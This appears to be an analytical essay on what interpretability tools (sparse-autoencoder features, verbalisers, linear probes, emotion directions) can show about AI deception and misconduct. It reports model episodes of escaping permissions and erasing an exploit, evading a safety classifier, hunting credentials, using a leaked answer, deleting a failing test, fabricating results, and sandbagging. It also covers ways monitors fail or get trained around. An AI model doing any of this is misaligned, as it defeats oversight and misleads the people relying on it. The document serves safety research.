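| Emptied files because it had no tool for deleting them | Guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing | A bug had removed the deletion tool |
| Searched a running program's memory for credentials | Security risks and data leaks; unsafe and risky code | Verbaliser: "longshot" and "risky" |
| Tried to get around a safety classifier that had blocked a setting, and was blocked again | Policy violation; evasion; secrecy | Verbaliser: the task "legitimately requires" it |
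| Gained forbidden privileges and erased the exploit | Malware; strategic manipulation; concealed or deceptive actions | The model called its plan "sneaky"; verbaliser: "cleanup to avoid detection" |
| Submitted a leaked answer as its own | Cheating; avoiding suspicion; rationalising theft | The model discussed how to avoid looking suspicious |
| Deleted a test file that its changes had broken | Self-aware rule breaking | Verbaliser: worry about the grader |

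### What the labels can support

Contrasting pairs support a response claim better than a list of top examples does. The label on a feature picked from a transcript of misconduct has weaker support, because that transcript can't also be used to test the label. Anthropic gives no hit rate or false-alarm rate for any of the features in the table. At the threshold, each feature flags about 1% of transcripts like those in the reference set, but many features together can flag far more.

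That may be acceptable for deciding what to read, since Claude and then people check the results. It is a bigger problem when someone explains an incident by listing the suspicious-sounding features that were active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's analysis, numbers one feature 1,655,515, so the dictionary probably has more than 1.6 million features. With that many, a person might find a few suspicious labels for almost any code that deals with permissions. A fairer test would list the most active features for the exploit and for an innocent script that cleans up after itself, then ask people to identify which list came from the exploit.

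The best evidence for a content claim comes from the episode in which the safety classifier stopped the model from writing a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model left the setting out and planned a comment telling the user to add it when running the script. Features for secrecy and evasion fired as it wrote this. The text mentioned neither, so the features can't have been responding only to telltale words, as many supposed reasoning features did when Ma and colleagues inserted such words into ordinary text.

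In the same episode, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested that the model considered its workaround legitimate. Anthropic concludes that the features tracked an attempt to get around a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. This careful reading should also apply to the "concealed or deceptive actions" feature in the exploit.

The verbaliser and the features agree about the exploit, but they are not independent, because both depend on the same model's activations. If those activations mainly represented code that erases itself, a feature could respond to that, and the verbaliser, being a language model, could add "to avoid detection" because that is the usual reason for erasing an exploit. Anthropic's methods also do not always agree. When Anthropic looked for signs that the model knew it was being tested, a probe's results correlated only weakly with the verbaliser's.

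The emptied files are harder to interpret. Someone had asked the model for a code change that involved deleting files, and emptying them was a valid solution. Anthropic takes the guilt feature's activation to mean that the model represented this as morally wrong, and worries that rewarding such solutions would teach the model to ignore restrictions. But the feature might activate whenever the model does something other than what it was asked to do. Anthropic could test this by giving the model tasks that involve no restrictions but require it to substitute one harmless step for another. If the feature also activates on those tasks, "guilt" is the wrong label.

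### Steering towards misconduct and getting a refusal

Anthropic reports no intervention on the concealment feature, so there is no direct evidence that it contributed to the cover-up. Anthropic did steer the "unsafe and risky code" feature in the episode where the model searched for credentials. When Anthropic lowered the feature, the model stopped considering the search and did the task by ordinary means. Raising the feature also reduced the searching, but because the model more often declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, moderately raising a feature of this kind increased misconduct, and refusals replaced the misconduct only at higher strengths.

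Anthropic explains this by saying that these features encode both the idea of a forbidden action and a negative view of it. On this account, a small increase in a feature evokes the idea of the action, while a large one triggers a refusal. As evidence, Anthropic found that the ten emotion directions most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature were all negative and intense, such as "disgusted" and "enraged". But the highest cosine similarity was only 0.13, so no single emotion direction accounts for more than about 2% of the feature direction's squared length.

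The experiment is good evidence that the feature affects behaviour. It also shows that a label can be a poor guide to the effect of steering, since strengthening an "unsafe code" feature can reduce unsafe code. Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during training. It ran these analyses on several early versions of the model and has not seen the cover-ups in the final version, so a use claim about one version may not hold for the next.

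### Two conclusions from silence

In the episode with the leaked answer, Anthropic had told the model not to read certain database records. While fixing an unrelated problem, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included the answer. No worrying feature was active when it wrote the search, which Anthropic takes to suggest that the model found the answer by accident.

In the episode with the deleted test file, the verbaliser's output mentioned grading on about 10% of tokens, but Anthropic found no active SAE feature for awareness of a grader. Anthropic suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature, and did not conclude that the awareness was absent.

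Both conclusions may be correct. But if the SAE can lack a feature that represents being graded, it can also lack one that represents planning to look at a forbidden answer. Anthropic could check by setting up the same task so that the model searches for the answer on purpose. If the cheating features are reliably active while the model writes that search, their inactivity in the original episode is good evidence of an accident.

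The features also matter more in some episodes than in others. After seeing the leaked answer, the model wrote that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Anyone who read this would suspect a cover-up from the text alone. The exploit came with a plausible innocent reason, so the features matter more there. Together with the word "sneaky" and the verbaliser's descriptions, they make it likely that the model represented the clean-up as a way of avoiding notice. They don't show that this representation caused the clean-up, or that the model considered it wrong.

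### Knowing about a test

Anthropic's best-controlled intervention concerned evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Anthropic built three directions from pairs of prompts, one for recognising a test, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when watched. For comparison, it built directions the same way from pairs unrelated to safety, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

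When Anthropic subtracted the evaluation-related directions while the model ran, the model behaved moderately worse in automated safety tests. Most of the change came from the model being more willing to help with misuse. Its deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10.

The comparison makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of that size would have had the same effect, but it is weaker evidence of what the directions track. Prompts about being tested probably also make a model more cautious in general, so Anthropic would need to compare these prompts with ones that suggest danger but not a test.

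Anthropic also measured something close to a false-alarm rate. Evaluation awareness showed up in 7.6% of the model's turns in the safety tests, mostly without the model mentioning it. In 465 transcripts of ordinary coding work inside the company, the verbaliser's descriptions suggested it in 7 of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%. But the tests included dramatic situations that rarely arise in coding work, such as a customer trying to buy weapons-grade uranium. Anthropic acknowledges that false alarms might be more common in real high-stakes conversations.

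### From fixed labels to written explanations

Anthropic still draws conclusions about awareness from its models' activations. According to the later system card for Claude Mythos 5, interpretability analyses indicate that the model knows, while taking reckless or destructive actions, that they are transgressive. But the methods have changed. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, Anthropic gave transcripts to a Claude-based investigator equipped with a natural language autoencoder, which turns the activation at a given token into a written explanation. The investigator looked for places where the explanations differed from what the model had said or went beyond what its behaviour showed.

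In one conversation, the model wrote two strategies for a computer game and reported that one "wins decisively" in its own runs, although it had no tools for running code. The explanations at that point described the model as fabricating an experiment. This is a stronger case than the exploit because anyone can confirm from the transcript that the report was false. The explanations are needed only to support the further claim that the model represented the report as false.

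Written explanations avoid some of the problems with SAE labels. No one has to find the right feature in a dictionary, or worry that a general feature will fail to activate because a narrower one has absorbed it. But each explanation is in effect a new label, and is harder to test because it may never appear again. Anthropic also chose mostly transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, and told the investigator to look for discrepancies. That is a sensible way to find interesting cases, but it gives little evidence of how often the explanations are wrong.

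By November 2026, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 included scores for what such readings suggested. A judge rates each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the readings connect a state to a specific choice the model made (cheema, 2026, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*). For evaluation awareness, 43% of the transcripts from automated safety tests scored at least 6, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

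This comes from a judge's interpretation and not from an intervention, so it is weaker evidence for a use claim than it sounds. cheema objects that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of how evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The objection is fair, and Anthropic could make such an estimate with an experiment like the earlier one on Mythos Preview.

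### Probes for deception

Researchers who want to detect deception can train a probe on examples instead of relying on an SAE to have learned the right feature. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) gave a language model simple factual statements under two instructions, one to pretend to be honest and one to pretend to be deceptive. The probe learned to distinguish the model's activations under one instruction from those under the other.

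The probe then worked well on more realistic deception, such as hiding insider trading or deliberately doing badly on a safety test (sandbagging), with an AUROC above 0.96. With the threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, it caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, about 9% of its alerts would be correct.

It also sometimes fired on completely honest answers. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, attribute this partly to correlates the probe learned in training. They cite later work in which such probes flagged fiction and role-play, and a similar probe that seemed to separate recalling facts from other tasks, such as writing science fiction. This is unsurprising given the training method, because a model told to pretend to be a deceptive person is playing a part, and training on those examples doesn't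 determine whether the probe responds to the deception or to the role-play.

Natarajan and colleagues suspected that deception takes too many forms for one probe to detect them all. They wrote pairs of instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each pair using the language model Gemma 2 9B. The table compares the original instructions with whichever specialised pair worked best on each test.

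| Test | AUROC, original instructions | AUROC, best specialised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a falsehood | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| Spreading disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| Denying known facts under pressure | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of ten tests | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The score of 0.374 is worse than guessing, so on that test the general probe tended to give honest answers higher deception scores than dishonest ones. The right-hand column somewhat overstates how well specialised probes would work in use, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best one for each test after seeing the results. The best single probe, which they chose on separate examples, averaged only 0.721. But in experiments with artificial data, they found that a probe chosen in advance for a known kind of deception often beat the original.

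Probes trained on examples from the same test they were scored on did far better, reaching at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. So in nearly every test, the activations contain something that separates honest from deceptive answers. This need not be deception, since a probe can also use differences in length or prompt if deceptive answers in that test tend to be longer or follow a different prompt.

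A probe may be detecting text that gives the behaviour away. For example, a sandbagging model's prompt may tell it to sandbag, or the model may mention its plan while reasoning. In tests from 2026, a probe detected sandbagging with an AUROC of 0.89, but this fell to 0.51 once researchers filtered out telltale text. The probe had apparently relied on evidence in the transcript, which an ordinary text classifier could have detected without access to the activations.

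### Misleading people without lying

Some probes are designed to detect statements that a model represents as false. But people can deceive without saying anything false. In an American court case, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had one. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had one himself.

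In *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, Berger (2026) tested whether language models can deceive without making false statements and whether probes detect this. Berger discusses a definition from recent philosophy that can apply to AI systems, in which deception is behaviour that causes false beliefs, or lets them continue, and that occurs because those beliefs serve the system's goals. The definition does not require a false statement.

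In the first experiment, three small models answered 97 questions by choosing an honest answer, a false one or a misleading one. For example, a model asked what hippopotamuses eat could mislead by saying that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. When the models were given two examples and told to deceive without lying, Gemma chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 67 times. Mistral chose it 22 times, fewer than chance would predict.

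In the second experiment, Berger trained probes to distinguish true from false statements and applied them to all three kinds of answer. Berger trained one version of each probe on isolated statements and another on statements that answered a question.

| Model and training | Flagged lies | Flagged misleading answers | Flagged honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, isolated statements | 84% | 54% | 23% |
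| Llama, answers to questions | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Gemma, isolated statements | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma, answers to questions | 80% | 64% | 5% |
| Mistral, isolated statements | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral, answers to questions | 65% | 82% | 19% |

The probes trained on isolated statements missed roughly half the misleading answers. If a truth probe flags nothing, that is therefore poor evidence that a model isn't deceiving anyone, even if the probe is good at detecting lies.

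Training on answers to questions helped, and Berger suggests that those probes may have picked up something about deceptiveness itself. A simpler possibility is that they learned to detect bad answers, since a false statement and a remark about African predators are both bad answers to a question about hippopotamuses. Testing the probes on honest but irrelevant replies would distinguish the two explanations, because a probe for bad answers should flag those replies and a probe for deceptiveness should not.

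In the second experiment, the models also only read the answers, so the probes did not measure a model misleading anyone. Berger acknowledges that even the choices in the first experiment may have been instruction-following or role-play. He suggests that future work probe what a model represents the other person as believing and compare it with what the model represents as true. This would come much closer to what "deception" means, but further experiments would have to show that the model uses those representations when it deceives.

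### "Deception" features and reports of experience

Some conclusions depend almost entirely on a label. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) prompted language models to attend to their own processing and asked them about the result. In one model, they steered with SAE features labelled as related to deception and role-play. The model reported having experiences more often when they suppressed these features and less often when they amplified them.

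To conclude that the model had been lying when it denied having experiences, we would need to know that the features represent lying and that the model uses them to lie. At least three other readings fit the same result. The features might support role-play, including playing a helpful assistant that has no feelings. They might support the standard disclaimers about being an AI that companies train models to give. Or they might support disagreement, so that suppressing them makes the model say yes to almost anything.

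These readings predict different effects on questions whose answers we know. In the first row below, the model's instructions tell it to say that an open door is locked. In the last row, the model is playing a pirate in a story.

| Question | Usual answer | If the features support lying | Role-play | AI disclaimers | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the door locked? | Yes | Shifts to no | Shifts to no | Unchanged | Unchanged |
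| Did you eat breakfast today? | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shifts to yes | Shifts to yes |
| Is Paris in Italy? | No | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged | Shifts to yes |
| Are you a pirate? | Yes | Unchanged | Shifts to no | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Each reading has its own pattern across the four rows, so an experimenter could tell the readings apart by suppressing the features and asking many questions of each kind. A mixture of patterns would suggest that features grouped under one label do different things, and the experimenter should then steer with each feature separately.

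In a related check, Berg and colleagues found that suppressing the features also made the model more truthful on a standard set of questions about common misconceptions. This counts against the idea that suppression just makes the model agree with everything. But repeating a misconception isn't necessarily lying, since a person who believes it can repeat it sincerely. The features might make the model imitate what people commonly say rather than lie.

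Anthropic's steering results are another reason for caution. Raising the "unsafe and risky code" feature led the model to refuse, so raising a "deception" feature might likewise make a model more guarded, regardless of what the model represents about its own experience.

Even if the features do represent lying, the experiment would show only that the model represents its denials as false, and that representation could be wrong. Concluding that the model has experiences would require separate evidence that its representations of its own experience are accurate.

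### What emotion directions track

The same problem affects directions named after emotions. Anthropic derives these by comparing a model's activations on stories about characters who feel different emotions. In Mythos Preview, steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards "frustration", "paranoia", or personality traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect.

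Anthropic suggests that positive emotion directions push the model to act at once and negative ones push it to stop and think. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the directions may instead track kinds of situation, such as having a clear way forward or running out of options, which people tend to describe in emotional language. On this view, the direction labelled "desperation" would track being stuck, which correlates with desperation.

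Anthropic found that a "desperation" direction became more active as the model repeatedly failed at a task, then less active when the model found a way to cheat. In one case, the model was trying to prove something unprovable. The desperation direction became less active when the model settled on a trivial approach, and directions for hope and satisfaction became more active as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris argues that this pattern makes more sense if the directions track whether the model has a way forward, because the model had achieved nothing to be satisfied about.

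People are often satisfied with wrong answers, which weakens that argument. Peiris also points out that steering an earlier Claude model towards desperation made it cheat more without making its writing sound desperate. But an emotion can influence someone's choice without showing in their words.

Peiris has a stronger point about paranoia and perfectionism. Steering with either made the model more careful, even though paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a personality trait. This could be because both put the model in a situation that calls for caution, but it could also be because many different states make a model cautious.

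Peiris proposes deciding between the two views by measuring the emotion directions during the two cover-ups. Anthropic reported only SAE features and the verbaliser's descriptions for these episodes. The descriptions mentioned "escalating excitement" while the model was building the exploit, then shifted to the language of strategy when the model hid the evidence. If the emotion directions become inactive at that point while the concealment features stay active, monitoring emotions would miss an important kind of misconduct.

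That would be worth knowing, but it wouldn't settle what the directions track, because a model could have emotion-like states that play no part in concealment. A more direct test would separate emotions from the situations they usually accompany. Researchers could write stories about a calm person who has run out of options and a desperate person who has plenty. If the "desperation" direction activates for the calm person and not the desperate one, the label is wrong.

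### When a correlate is enough

For some purposes, it matters little whether a feature's label is correct. If activation along a "desperation" direction reliably rises before a model cheats, someone can use it as a warning whether the direction tracks an emotion, a situation or something else. Berger makes a similar point about truth probes, which can help find false or misleading statements whether or not the model has beliefs. Natarajan and colleagues recommend that an organisation decide which kinds of deception worry it most and use probes suited to those, instead of looking for one probe that detects deception in general.

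This is a reasonable position, and it holds a monitor to a less demanding standard. A smoke alarm responds to particles in the air, and is useful because in a house those particles and fire usually occur together. But the correlation has to hold where people use the monitor. A probe that depends on telltale text will fail when a model stops writing its plans down, which is also when access to the activations would be most valuable. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that positive emotion directions were about 0.6 standard deviations higher than normal just before a destructive action. If both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width, the moment before a destructive action would score higher than a comparable harmless moment only about 66% of the time, so this signal would be weak on its own.

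Training can also weaken the correlation between a feature and the behaviour it is used to detect. If a company penalised a model whenever its concealment feature fired, the model might learn to conceal things without activating the feature. Anthropic sometimes fixed problems in training that its monitoring had revealed, but it never trained the model directly on feature activations. Avoiding such training helps to keep the features informative, but it doesn't fully protect them, because fixing the problems that a monitor catches may leave behind those that it misses.

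A feature that only correlates with deception can justify saying "this transcript deserves a look", but this practical defence does not extend to "the model knew it was deceiving us". That statement needs evidence for both a content claim, about what the model represented, and a use claim, about how that representation affected its actions. The claim that a model never deceives is even harder to support, because it relies on the feature's inactivity to rule out every form that deception might take.

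| Safety claim | What is needed if the feature fires | What is needed if it stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Raise an alert:** this transcript needs review | A higher firing rate on misconduct than on similar innocent cases in deployment, and few enough false alarms for people to check | To skip a review, a low miss rate on the kinds of misconduct that matter, measured on cases found by other means |
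| **Explain an incident:** the model knew it was hiding something | Tests that rule out likely correlates, and an intervention at normal strength that changes the concealment but not similar innocent actions | To call it an accident, evidence that the feature fires when a model does the same thing deliberately, and a search for the information in other features |
| **Declare a model free of a trait:** this model does not deceive | One firing that other evidence confirms as deception is enough to refute the claim; an unconfirmed firing calls for investigation | Low miss rates for all important forms of deception, including subtle and unprompted ones, in this version of the model, along with behavioural tests that the model does not recognise as tests |
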